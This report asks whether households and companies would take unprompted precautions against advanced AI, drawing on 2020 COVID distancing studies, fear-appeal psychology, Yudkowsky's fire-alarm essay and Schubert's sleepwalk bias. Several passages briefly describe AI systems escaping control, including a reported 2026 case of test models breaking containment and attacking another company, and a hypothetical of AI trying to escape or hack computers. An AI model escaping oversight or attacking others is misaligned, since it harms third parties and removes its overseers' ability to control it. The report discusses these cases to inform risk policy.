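# Whether people and companies would take precautions against advanced AI unprompted

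## The 2020 distancing finding and the question it raises for AI

Spontaneous private precaution is protective action that people or organisations take without a legal order. Examples include a family staying home during an epidemic before any lockdown, and a company keeping risky software off its computers although no regulator has asked it to. How well a country copes with a new danger depends partly on its government and partly on how much of this precaution its people take. Nobody yet knows how much to expect in response to the dangers that many researchers fear from advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

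In the spring of 2020, Americans cut their visits to shops, restaurants and other businesses by more than half within about six weeks, and government orders account for only a small part of that fall. Judging whether people and companies would react to AI in a similar way depends first on what the pandemic evidence establishes.

### Separating fear from law

The virus frightened people into staying home and, in the same weeks, led states and counties to issue shelter-in-place orders, so it is hard to tell from timing alone which caused a fall in shopping. To separate the two effects, the University of Chicago economists Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, lockdown, and diversion*, used location records that the company SafeGraph collects from almost 45 million mobile phone users, about a tenth of the devices in the United States. The records gave them weekly counts of customers at more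 than 2.25 million businesses in 110 industries from March 1 to May 16, 2020.

They compared similar businesses on either side of a policy border within the same commuting zone, which NBER's *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business* (2020) defines as a county or cluster of counties that forms a local economy. In the Quad Cities area, for example, Moline and Rock Island, Illinois, had a stay-at-home order, while Davenport and Bettendorf, just over the border in Iowa, never did. Elsewhere the two sides differed only in timing, as when Illinois issued its order on March 20 and Wisconsin waited until the following week. On a podcast from the university's Becker Friedman Institute, Goolsbee used barbers to explain the logic. If the order drove behaviour, trips to the barber should have collapsed on the Illinois side and held steady, or even risen, on the Iowa side. Instead,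 trips fell by nearly the same amount on both sides.

In simplified form, the regression behind this comparison is:

ln(daily visits to a store) = store effect + zone-by-week effect + β × order + γ × local deaths + error

The store effect accounts for permanent differences between businesses, and the zone-by-week effect accounts for everything a local area shares in a given week, including its general level of fear. β therefore measures the gap between neighbouring businesses with and without an order. With only the store effect and the order in the equation, orders appear to cut visits by more than 70 log points, or roughly half. Adding local deaths shrinks that estimate by a quarter, and adding the zone-by-week effect brings it down to a little over 7%. Total visits fell by 60 percentage points, and Goolsbee and Syverson conclude that legal orders explain only 7 of them.

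The estimate holds up well, coming out almost the same where one side never had an order and where the two sides acted at different times. Visits fell by 7.4% when governments imposed orders and rose by 6.8% when they repealed them, so there was no pent-up rush back to the shops. Goolsbee and Syverson also looked for two kinds of behaviour that would make orders seem stronger than they were. They found a little rushing to finish errands in the last week before an order, and no sign of people crossing the border to escape one.

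The remaining 53 points are voluntary distancing, the fall in outings that no order required. Several patterns link it to fear of infection. Visits were already falling before most orders took effect, and they fell in nearly the same way in counties about to impose an order and in neighbouring counties that did not. They also fell further where more people had died, even among counties in the same commuting zone in the same week. Taken at face value, the estimated effect of deaths would account for a fall of around 30%, half of the total.

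Customers also moved from busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade. Goolsbee and Syverson ranked the businesses in each industry and state by their traffic in January, before the virus arrived. At the low point in April, visits were down by more than 70% at the busiest fifth and by about 45% at the quietest fifth. The pattern was even stronger in trades with no online alternative, such as barbers, hotels and car repair, so better websites at large stores don't seem to explain it.

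In this report, diversion means switching to a supplier that seems safer without giving up the activity. Goolsbee and Syverson use the word mainly for a related shift caused by the orders themselves. Restrictions on restaurants and bars cut visits to them by almost 30% and raised visits to grocery stores and other food shops by 27%. The law thus had a modest effect on how much people went out but considerably changed where they went.

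Goolsbee and Syverson later repeated the analysis for two more periods. In the summer of 2020, when many states ended their orders, repeal raised visits by about 7.7% relative to neighbouring counties. In the autumn and early winter, when several states brought back orders or advisories, visits fell by 8.9%. The later policy data were coarser because they no longer had a full national record of county orders. Local deaths still kept customers away, however, so the reaction was more than a panic of the first few weeks.

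### What the finding leaves open

These findings don't show that lockdown orders were useless, because phone records count visits rather than infections or spending. Goolsbee and Syverson themselves point out that if bars spread the virus more than grocery shops do, an order that moves people from bars to grocery shops may slow an epidemic even when the total number of outings barely changes.

Estimates of how much government orders mattered vary. Gupta and colleagues, whose work Goolsbee and Syverson discuss in the working-paper version of their study, attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state distancing policy, although they could not rule out that the fall began earlier. *Impacts of Social Distancing Policies on Mobility and COVID-19 Case Growth* (2020) linked state orders to lower mobility, and lower mobility to the growth of cases, and concluded that the orders were highly effective.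 It added that the true effect may be smaller where people had already changed their behaviour. That caveat could matter a great deal, given how much Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate shrank once they controlled for local conditions. Several other US studies support Goolsbee and Syverson's smaller figure, according to the literature review in *Japan's voluntary lockdown*.

Some of the distancing counted as voluntary may have been a response to official warnings. Americans' movements changed abruptly around March 13, the day of the national emergency declaration, and *Human Mobility Trends during the COVID-19 Pandemic in the United States* (2020) suggests that the declaration may have raised public awareness. No state had yet ordered its residents to stay home; California was the first, on March 19, according to *What drives the effectiveness of social distancing in combating COVID-19*. Goolsbee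 and Syverson likewise found that state emergency declarations, which placed few direct limits on consumers, reduced visits. Even a lockdown order may work partly as a signal of how bad things are. If an order in Rock Island alarmed people in Davenport, visits would fall in both towns, and the border comparison would count the shared part of that fall as voluntary. The study therefore isolates behaviour without a binding order, but it cannot show what people would have done if officials had said nothing.

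Even a large private response may not be enough, because of what economists call an externality, a cost or benefit of someone's act that falls on others and so does not enter that person's own calculation. A shopper in 2020 risked both catching the virus and passing it on, but only catching it endangered the shopper. In an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where both economists work, Syverson said that people take care only until the annoyance and inconvenience equal the benefit to themselves. He therefore saw a sound economic case for restrictions beyond what people would choose. Goolsbee said on the podcast that if 95% of people are careful and 5% are reckless, the 5% can still do terrible damage to everyone's efforts.

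Private caution seems to have reached a limit. *Observed mobility behavior data reveal social distancing inertia* (2020) reports that distancing rose quickly in early and mid-March, then stopped improving after about two weeks, although cases kept climbing. Stay-at-home orders did not increase distancing much either. The paper interprets this to mean that the people who were able and willing to stay home had already done so.

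### The dangers people fear from AI

The dangers that people associate with advanced AI are far more varied than those of a virus, which is one hazard with one main route to its victims. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international assessment with guidance from more than 100 experts, sort the AI dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions range from invented facts and faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI, and include lost jobs and a decline in people's ability to think and choose for themselves.

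Many of these concerns centre on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that agents do this with little or no human oversight. Bengio and colleagues think this heightens the risks, because people have less chance to step in before a failure does harm. Loss of control could also be passive, without any dramatic failure, if people and institutions come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control gradually weakens.

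The most extreme scenarios are those in which all or almost all humans die. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies these by whether anyone intends to kill and, if so, whether it is a state, another institution, an individual or the AI itself. Critch and Tsimerman described the scenarios partly because people who hear warnings of extinction often ask "But how?", and they hope that concrete answers will build public support for prevention. Such answers also matter for private precaution, because it is hard for people to guard against a danger without some idea of how it would reach them.

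A warning shot, meaning a harmful or alarming event that shows a larger danger is possible before that danger arrives, might supply that picture. Some writers use the term more narrowly. The forum post *preparing for a warning shot* uses it to mean a public display of misalignment (an AI acting against human intentions) that falls short of an existential catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI, one of the leading AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models), disclosed that models under test had broken out of their containment and attacked another company. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that observers called it the first real-world case of a loss-of-control scenario, and that many called it a warning shot. The immediate consequences were limited.

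If local deaths could empty the shops in 2020, perhaps a small AI disaster could change behaviour just as quickly. Some people who work on AI safety hope so, but *the myth of ai warning shots as cavalry* describes this hope as a fantasy of easy support. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more formal objection, using a model of the race to build artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). In the model, a disaster harms the leader of the race and the follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares leading with following. A warning shot can make everyone expect greater harm and still leave the pressure to deploy first almost unchanged, unless it also leads to something like liability rules that change what each side stands to gain or lose.

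The conclusion follows from the assumption that the harm is symmetrical, and it is about developers in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. Ordinary users and businesses are in a different position, so someone could accept the whole model and still expect a frightened public to stop using certain products.

### Why the answer matters

How much private precaution to expect affects how much a slow government costs. Suppose a county in 2020 issued its shelter-in-place order two weeks late. On Goolsbee and Syverson's estimate, it gave up about 7 percentage points of the reduction in visits for those two weeks, because residents had already made most of the cut themselves. Now suppose that nobody had stayed home unprompted and that only an order could have produced the full fall. The same delay would have forfeited all 60 points, more than eight times as much. (The sum is in visits.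 In infections or deaths it could look quite different.)

Delay may be especially hard to avoid with AI. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The problem would get worse if AI systems took over AI research and progress sped up sharply as a result. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) predicts that such an acceleration would leave less time to adapt, so it recommends that institutions prepare emergency plans and learn to respond faster.

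Households and companies can act before a legislature does, and on weaker evidence. If they took early precautions against AI dangers, as shoppers did against the virus, they would have some protection before governments acted. If they did not, they would lack that protection for the whole delay, and forecasts that assume a pandemic-style reaction would understate the harm. The economist Charles Jones has used the response to Covid-19 as a benchmark for AI risk, while acknowledging that the analogy has many limitations. How well the analogy holds depends largely on whether AI dangers share the conditions that made people react so fast in 2020, such as a threat they could see in their own county.

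## When people take precautions without being told to

People who stayed home in March 2020 gave up haircuts, dinners and sometimes wages, and most of them presumably thought the safety was worth it. Economists describe that choice as weighing what people give up by taking a precaution against the harm it prevents. Psychologists pay more attention to how people judge a danger and whether they believe they can do anything about it. The two approaches overlap considerably, and together they suggest when people are likely to take precautions without being forced to.

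### What staying home was worth

On the economists' account, someone who considers only their own interests takes a precaution when:

fall in own chance of harm × size of the loss > cost of acting

We can call this the private test. To apply it to a deadly disease, we need a dollar value for the loss of a life, which economists usually estimate from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024) puts the common estimate of this "value of a statistical life" at about $11 million in 2020 dollars.

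Suppose that staying home for two months cuts a person's chance of infection by 10 percentage points, that an infection carries a 0.3% chance of death, and that the person values their life at $10 million. Staying home is then worth:

0.10 × 0.003 × $10,000,000 = $3,000

An office worker who can do the job from a kitchen table may well find that two months without restaurants and haircuts costs less than that. (The sum counts only deaths. Adding the misery of a serious illness would make staying home worth more.)

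The answer varies greatly from person to person. If a young person's chance of dying from an infection is 0.01%, the same two months at home are worth only $100, and missing a few parties could outweigh that. Someone who cannot work from home has the full $3,000 to gain but loses their wages. *Corona Games* (Pejó and Biczok, 2020) puts an average American's pay at roughly $1,000 a week. Eight weeks at home would cost that person $8,000, so they would go to work even if the virus were twice as deadly.

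The gain also depends on the value placed on a life. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* uses a baseline of $4.47 million per life because Covid-19 killed mostly older people, who had fewer years left to live. At that value, the gain in the first example falls from $3,000 to about $1,340.

People can also vary how much of a precaution they take. Someone cutting back on outings drops the least important ones first, so each further cut is a greater sacrifice. They stop at the point Syverson described to Chicago Booth, where the burden on them balances the benefit to them. *Epidemics with Behavior* (2021) builds the same trade-off into a model of an outbreak, in which people distance more as infections rise and less as distancing becomes more burdensome. Private caution therefore tends to weaken as soon as it brings the number of cases down.

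People also take fewer precautions than would be best for society. According to VoxEU's *COVID 19 infection externalities herd immunity versus containment strategies*, people perceived the cost of becoming infected as about $80,000, while the cost to society was about $286,000, partly because each infected person may start a chain of further infections. On those figures, cutting someone's chance of infection by 10 percentage points is worth $8,000 to that person and $28,600 to society. Someone who would lose $15,000 by staying home therefore goes out, even though staying home would bring a total benefit of nearly twice that amount. *Epidemic Spreading and Equilibrium Social Distancing in Heterogeneous Networks* (2020) proves more generally, for a simple network of contacts, that a planner acting for everyone would have more people isolate than would choose to.

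### Fear and the ability to cope

Protection motivation theory, which Rogers (1975) proposed, tries to describe how people decide whether to protect themselves from a threat. In the theory, a frightening message leads people to judge how bad the event would be, how likely it is, and how well the recommended response would protect them. According to Newcastle University's *Protection Motivation Theory*, Rogers added three factors in 1983: people's confidence that they can carry out the response, the drawbacks of doing so, and the rewards of carrying on as before.

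The revised theory groups these judgements into an appraisal of the threat and an appraisal of one's ability to cope with it. A smoker, for instance, weighs the likelihood and severity of lung cancer against the pleasure of smoking. The smoker also judges whether quitting would help, whether they could manage it, and how bad withdrawal would be.

Most of these judgements have a counterpart in the private test, but people may combine them differently. The private test multiplies its factors, so if any of them is zero, there is no reason to act. Rogers's original theory multiplied them as well. He later tested this by telling 89 undergraduates about a hypothetical danger and varying its severity, its probability and the effectiveness of the response. *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals* (Rogers, 1985) found that the students added the three together. If people generally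 do this, a terrifying danger could persuade them to take a precaution that barely works, and an easy, effective precaution could become common even when the danger is unlikely. But the experiment was small and measured only intentions, so it can't settle the matter.

The communication researcher Kim Witte thinks that fear and coping interact more sharply. In her extended parallel process model, people first ask whether a threat is serious and concerns them. If not, they ignore it. If so, they ask whether they can do anything effective about it. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte 1995) uses skin cancer as an example. Someone who trusts sunscreen reduces the danger by buying some, while someone who thinks it is already too late tries to reduce the fear instead, by refusing to think about cancer or denying the risk. Witte also expects that as a threat grows and the remedy stays the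 same, people who had been coping will at some point suddenly give up.

Her account of radon, a gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer, shows the opposite extreme. In 1988, US health and environmental officials said that 80 million households should test for it. The test was simple and cheap, and households could deal with the problem without waiting for the government. But hardly anyone responded, because people assumed that radon levels in their own homes were below average. They also underestimated how serious the gas was.

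Witte suggests that people living next to a nuclear reactor may manage their fear through denial, avoidance or angry protests. Her model's grouping of protests with the other two seems doubtful, because a protest might get the reactor closed or made safer. Where no household can protect itself, collective pressure may be the most effective response available.

Psychologists have run many experiments on "fear appeals", messages that describe a danger and recommend a way to avoid it. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled 248 samples with more than 27,000 participants. On average, the messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the recommended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. The effect was 0.43 when the message said that the response worked or that the audience could manage it, and 0.21 when it said neither. Messages without such reassurance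 still helped on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which they backfired.

That counts against the strongest reading of Witte's claim, but some people may still turn to denial. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), by Witte and Allen, found that people reacted most defensively when they felt strong fear and saw little prospect of coping. The average response can still improve modestly even if some people avoid the threat.

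Telling people that a recommended act works seems more useful than telling them they can do it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of reassurance separately across 158 comparisons. Messages that said the act works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages that did not address whether it works. Telling people they could do it made almost no difference (0.29 with the statement and 0.31 without). Only one of the experiments varied the two independently, so the result depends mostly on comparing different studies.

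Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that messages had about twice the effect when they asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, as when they asked for a repeated one, such as regular exercise. Messages that stressed only how severe a danger was did not reliably change behaviour, while messages that stressed the audience's own risk did, although the estimates are too imprecise to show a clear difference between the two. In about four-fifths of the samples, researchers measured the result on the same day as the message, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes people start taking a precaution than of what makes them continue.

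### What people reported in spring 2020

A study from the first week of the pandemic in the United States tests these ideas outside the laboratory. Wise, Zbozinek and colleagues (2020), in *Changes in risk perception and self-reported protective behaviour during the first week*, surveyed 1,591 Americans between March 11 and March 16, before any state had ordered its residents to stay home. They questioned 375 of them again about five days after the first survey. In that short time, people came to think infection more likely, washed their hands more, stayed home more and lost interest in attending events.

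The best predictor of both hand washing and staying home was how likely people thought they were to catch the virus. How ill they expected to become did not predict either behavior, perhaps because half of the participants were 30 or younger. Beliefs about the chance of infecting someone else, and the harm that person might suffer, also did not predict either behavior once Wise and colleagues had accounted for the other beliefs in the survey. Yet participants rated the likelihood of passing on an infection at 66 on average, on a scale from 0 to 100, and expected the other person to fare worse than themselves.

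The survey also found a group of 135 people who were taking hardly any precautions. They were similar to the other participants in age and education, but they felt personally unaffected and did not look for information about the virus. Most participants had a milder form of this attitude and rated their own chance of infection below that of the average person in their neighbourhood.

All of this comes from people's own reports, and the correlation doesn't prove that perceived risk caused the caution. Officials were also issuing advice at the time. On March 15, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended avoiding gatherings of 50 or more people, and President Trump lowered the number to 10 the next day. Still, the pattern held when Wise and colleagues repeated the analysis on the quarter of the sample they had set aside.

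In May 2020, Stanford researchers and their colleagues asked 1,127 people living under stay-at-home orders what they had cut back on, and what they would have cut back on without an order. *Study highlights the importance of risk perceptions during pandemic shutdowns*, an account from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that 79% had cut dining out by "a lot" and about 40% had done the same with grocery shopping. People said they would have cut back less without an order, but still substantially, and most on the activities they considered riskiest. The private test predicts the larger cut in dining out, since people can eat at home but still have to get food. Hypothetical answers are weaker evidence than phone records of actual visits, but here the two agree.

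The participants greatly overestimated the risk. They thought they had a 40% chance of catching the virus at a grocery store and a 62% chance in a shared ride, when about 0.5% of Americans were infected. These figures measure different things, but that can't explain so wide a gap. Someone who believed the grocery figure and otherwise matched the $3,000 example would value skipping the trip at $12,000. People seem to apply something like the private test to the danger they perceive, so they can be more cautious than the facts justify about a heavily publicized danger and take no precautions against one they haven't noticed. The participants were much better at judging relative risk. Those with existing illnesses, for example, correctly thought they were more vulnerable than others.

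### Five conditions for unforced precaution

Together, the private test and the psychological evidence suggest that people are likely to protect themselves without an order when:

- they see the risk as personal, meaning that it could plausibly reach them and not just people in general;
- they know of something they can do about it;
- the act works for the person who takes it;
- the cost is bearable;
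- they see signs that other people are acting too.

In the spring of 2020, all five conditions held for much of the population. Covid-19 was killing people nearby, everyone knew how to stay home, and doing so clearly lowered the chance of infection. Many office workers could keep their pay, and anyone could see the empty streets.

These are tendencies rather than strict requirements. If people add up their reasons as Rogers's students did, a strong case on one condition could partly make up for a weak one on another. How much each condition matters also varies with the danger. In computer security studies reviewed by Newcastle University, people's intention to back up their data depended on whether they thought backups worked and whether they felt able to make them. In another study, of safe behaviour online, people's intentions were not linked to the severity of the threat or to how vulnerable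 they felt.

The evidence is also uneven. It is fairly good on the effects of personal risk and of having a precaution that works, but thinner on the effect of knowing what to do. A fear appeal by definition recommends an action, so experiments with fear appeals show little about people who are frightened and don't know how to respond.

The condition about other people is the least certain, because their precautions can make someone either more or less likely to take precautions too. *Nash SIR* (2020), a model of strategic behaviour in an epidemic, includes both effects. When others stay home, going out becomes safer, which weakens the reason to distance. But there is also less to go out for, so people give up less by distancing.

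Pejó and Biczok's model of mask wearing brings out the weakening effect. Alice is about to meet Bob, and each has a 50% chance of being infected without knowing it. An infection would cost Alice $1,000 in lost pay, and she thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will wear a mask. She should then wear one herself if it costs less than:

$1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = $125

The two middle factors are the chance that Bob is infected and the chance that Alice is not. The last is the chance that Bob comes without a mask. If Alice knew he would wear one, the limit would fall to zero and she would not bother.

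Similarly, people in the Stanford survey who thought they were at high risk of serious illness said they were more likely to go to the grocery store once an order was in force. Maria Polyakova, one of the study's lead authors, thinks they may have felt safer because everyone else was staying in. Other people's caution can also signal that a danger is real or make caution feel normal, but the evidence is mixed. In one study in Newcastle University's review, social influence did not affect whether academic staff intended to adopt anti-plagiarism software. Signs that others are acting probably matter most when a precaution works only if many people take it.

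### Protecting oneself and reducing the hazard

Some precautions protect the person or company taking them, some reduce the danger to people in general, and some do both. People and companies that consider only their own protection have little reason to take precautions that mostly benefit others.

Pejó and Biczok illustrate the difference with two kinds of mask, an expensive one that protects only the wearer and a cheap one that protects only the people nearby. When an infected person meets a healthy one, and both know who is infected, the best outcome for the pair is for the infected person to wear the cheap mask. But that person would pay for it and gain nothing, so if they are selfish they go without, and the healthy person has to buy the expensive mask. The model ignores conscience and the legal consequences of deliberately infecting someone, so it describes what self-interest alone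 would lead people to do rather than how they actually behave.

They see the same problem in defences against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Blocking the traffic at its source would be far more efficient, but internet providers block it at the target because they fear paying for protection that others would get for free.

Staying home in 2020 avoided much of this conflict because it both protected the person doing it and reduced the hazard. Someone who skipped a restaurant meal purely out of self-interest also removed a possible carrier from the room. People did a great deal of distancing because they feared for themselves, and it protected others too. Wise and colleagues' participants could therefore slow the epidemic without being motivated much by the danger to others.

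A seat belt, by contrast, protects almost no one but its wearer, since it does nothing to prevent a crash. Seat belts are familiar, effective and nearly free, yet Newcastle University's review lists them among the precautions that people often skip. The private test suggests a reason. Suppose a belt lowers the chance of death on one short trip by 1 in 20 million. At $10 million a life, buckling up is worth 50 cents, so a little discomfort or forgetfulness is enough to stop someone from doing it. The benefit over a lifetime of driving is much larger, but drivers decide one trip at a time.

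A smoke alarm, too, mainly protects the householder who installs it, although in an apartment building an early warning may also save the neighbours. The householder decides once and is protected for years, so it should be easier to persuade people to install an alarm than to wear a seat belt. But radon tests were also cheap and easy, so the decision to install an alarm still depends on the householder believing that a fire could happen in their own home.

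A tetanus shot protects only the person who gets it, because tetanus does not spread from one person to another. A vaccine against a contagious disease can also protect others, as staying home did, but this lets people free ride. Once enough other people are immune, an unvaccinated person is fairly safe without the cost or worry of getting the vaccine. Pejó and Biczok describe an earlier model in which the stable outcome is "wait and see", with people putting off vaccination to benefit from others' immunity and to learn from them whether the vaccine is safe.

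Joining a consumer boycott may do little to protect the person who joins. If the product itself endangers its buyers, as contaminated food does, avoiding it protects them. But if people boycott a company because its factory might poison a river, each of them faces nearly the same danger whether or not they join. Suppose a boycott by a million people would lower everyone's chance of death by 1 in 10,000. If each participant contributes equally, one person's participation lowers that chance by 1 in 10 billion, which is worth a tenth of a cent to that person and $300,000 across a country of 300 million people. In practice, a company may change course only when enough customers leave. Most participants would then make no difference and a few would be decisive, but none of them can know in advance which they will be.

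People do join boycotts, so something other than the private test must motivate them, and it may be a sense of moral duty. Newcastle University's review describes a study in which people who felt morally obliged to act against climate change were more likely to intend to do so, and adding this feeling to protection motivation theory improved its predictions. But the study only measured intentions. Fear seems to contribute little for dangers of this kind. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, fear appeals about the environment and society had an effect of only 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer.

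## Whether dangers from AI appear as personal risks

In April 2020, Americans deciding whether to eat out could look up how many people in their county had died of Covid-19. The figure was local and recent, and it described a harm they could suffer by eating out. Goolsbee and Syverson found that shoppers stayed away more where the figure was higher, and in a survey by Wise and colleagues, nothing predicted caution better than people's sense of their own risk. For AI to provoke a similar reaction, people would need a similar signal, such as news that AI had recently harmed others in their town or users of the same product.

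### Which AI dangers people can see

Fraud and data loss are the AI dangers that come closest to appearing as personal risks. Someone who sends money to a caller with a cloned copy of their daughter's voice will probably learn of the loss within days and know exactly how much money is gone. Friends who hear the story can easily imagine answering the same call. But the victim may never find out whether the caller used AI, and no county publishes a weekly count of AI-assisted frauds. Data loss is harder to notice, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original where it was. The people named in the file usually depend on whoever held it to tell them.

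When an AI agent attacks a third party, the first victim is usually an organisation. The public reads about a break-in at a company many have never heard of, and their own use of AI does not affect the chance of another. They may still be harmed if the company held their data or ran a service they need, but they have to reason through several steps to see that risk in the headline.

People would get even less warning of AI being misused to build weapons. If AI gradually made it easier to build a biological weapon, there would be no deaths until someone used one. After an attack, the local death count might be as clear as in 2020, and people would probably stay home again. That would protect them from the disease but do nothing about the AI that helped build the weapon, and they might not learn of AI's role for months.

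The worst kind of loss of control over AI may have no smaller version that people could notice first. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) point out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) does not destroy a tenth of the planet. By contrast, deaths from a virus rise from one to ten to a thousand, and people can react along the way.

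A slow loss of human influence is the hardest danger to see. A company might let an AI system write its job adverts and, some years later, choose whom to hire. Each step would save time, nobody would be harmed on any particular day, and the people involved may feel better off throughout.

The worse a danger from AI could become, the less of it people can generally see in advance. With Covid-19, by contrast, people could see around them the harm they most needed to avoid.

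### The fire-alarm argument

People don't always need a personal signal of danger before they act. Many will leave a building because everyone else is leaving, even if they haven't seen a fire. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks AI will never produce such a cue. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) starts from an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley published in 1968.

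They asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that soon began to fill with smoke. A student sitting alone responded to the smoke 75% of the time. With two actors in the room who pretended not to care, a student responded only 10% of the time. Latané and Darley also put eight groups of three real students in the room, and five of the groups did nothing, even when the smoke was thick enough to make them cough. If three students had each behaved as they would alone, the chance that at least one of them responded would have been:

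1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

Only three of the eight groups (38%) responded. That is a small sample, but Yudkowsky says the later versions of the experiment he has read also found a large effect.

Psychologists explain this as pluralistic ignorance. Each student is unsure whether the smoke matters and doesn't want to look panicky, so they all try to seem calm while glancing at each other. Each then takes the others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong.

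A fire alarm solves this problem by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish by walking out. This works even though Yudkowsky considers an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. He expects plenty of warning signs from AI but no alarm, because people will be able to argue about what every sign means until artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived.

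One of his reasons is that a breakthrough can look remote shortly before it happens, even to the people who make it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that nobody could sustain a chain reaction in uranium, but three years later he oversaw one. Outsiders are in an even worse position, because progress depends on what the best-informed team knows, and outsiders can only judge by what they know themselves.

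People also reinterpret achievements after they happen. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned both about progress in AI and that chess was easier to automate than they had thought. Anyone who wanted to play down the result could stress how easy chess was to automate.

Yudkowsky doubts that confident forecasts of a distant AGI are well founded. At a conference where most of a panel of famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody would achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. He also cites a survey by Grace and colleagues, in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation within 121 years. Others, who were asked a slightly different question about every task, said 44 years. One reader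 of the essay suggested that the first group may have given a very late date for all occupations to stay consistent with the dates they had just estimated for individual ones.

The essay addresses researchers who wanted to put off work on AI safety, and it applies only partly to the general public. Embarrassment matters most when other people are watching, as when a scientist announces that AGI is near or a manager takes a popular AI tool away from a whole office. People can privately stop telling a chatbot about their health without risking looking foolish, just as few people had to explain why they avoided restaurants in March 2020. Yudkowsky's claim that the signs will remain debatable applies better to the public, since people who doubt a danger exists have little reason to guard against it even in private.

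Another reader pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they practiced fire drills at school as children. If that is right, a government might be able to create an alarm for AI by announcing in advance which events would trigger it and what people should do. The national emergency declaration of March 13, 2020 may have worked partly like such an alarm, even though people had not practiced responding to it.

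### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, warns of the opposite mistake. He argues that forecasters too often expect too little of people and assume they will sleepwalk into a disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do too little to avert a revolution. Schubert sees the same error in predictions of environmental collapse and of chaos from the Y2K computer bug, which left out much of the work that people then did to prevent these disasters.

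He suggests two causes. One is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will try to change it. The other is that forecasters fail to separate predictions from warnings. An engineer who says that a dam will burst may mean that it will burst unless someone repairs it, and the warning may prompt the repair.

Readers replied by citing disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War and the financial crisis of 2008. Schubert answered that he claimed only that people expect sleepwalking more often than it happens. One reader noted that a proper test would need a representative sample of predictions, which would be hard to collect, so the claim rests on hand-picked cases. The pandemic is another case that supports it. In early March 2020, behavioural scientists advising the British government doubted that the public would obey a strict lockdown, but compliance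 was higher than expected.

Schubert's list of five circumstances that make sleepwalking more likely is more useful than the general claim. The pandemic and AI compare on them as follows:

| Sleepwalking is more likely when | Covid-19, spring 2020 | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| The disaster arrives too fast for people to react | Mostly no: it spread over weeks, and people could stay home at once | Varies: fraud grows gradually, but a sudden jump in AI abilities might leave little time |
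| People can't tell whether it will happen, or can't easily observe it | Yes at first, but no by mid-March | Yes for loss of control and lost influence, less so for fraud |
| It is not vivid enough to override more immediate concerns | No | Partly: incidents make headlines, but people find AI useful every day |
| Conflict or free riding stands in the way | Partly: staying home helped others, but also the person who did it | Yes: developers compete, and one user's restraint hardly changes the danger |
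| The problem is technically harder than people first thought | No, as far as staying home goes | Probably: developers still struggle to contain their own agents |

AI does worse than Covid-19 on every line, but the lines don't matter equally to everyone. To keep an AI agent away from its bank account, a household needs to notice the danger, but it doesn't need to solve the technical problem of controlling agents or get rival developers to agree. Households might therefore react to AI-assisted fraud somewhat as they reacted to the virus. Loss of control, by contrast, has nearly every feature that Schubert associates with sleepwalking, and he lists AGI as a possible example of a danger that people can't observe well. He also suspects that forecasters vary their expectations too little from one danger to another. A single prediction of how the public will respond to AI would probably repeat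 that mistake.

Schubert later applied his view to AI accidents. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn, who now heads the AI testing company Apollo Research, imagined a future in which someone uses AI to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and other AI systems try to escape or hack computers. The public forgets each event as quickly as it would forget an oil spill. Schubert found this implausible. He argued that oil spills are familiar, and one spill doesn't normally make people expect more and more of them, but an accident with a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year would frighten people about what might come next. Covid-19 was also new, poorly understood and growing, which makes his reply more plausible, although people can be alarmed without taking precautions.

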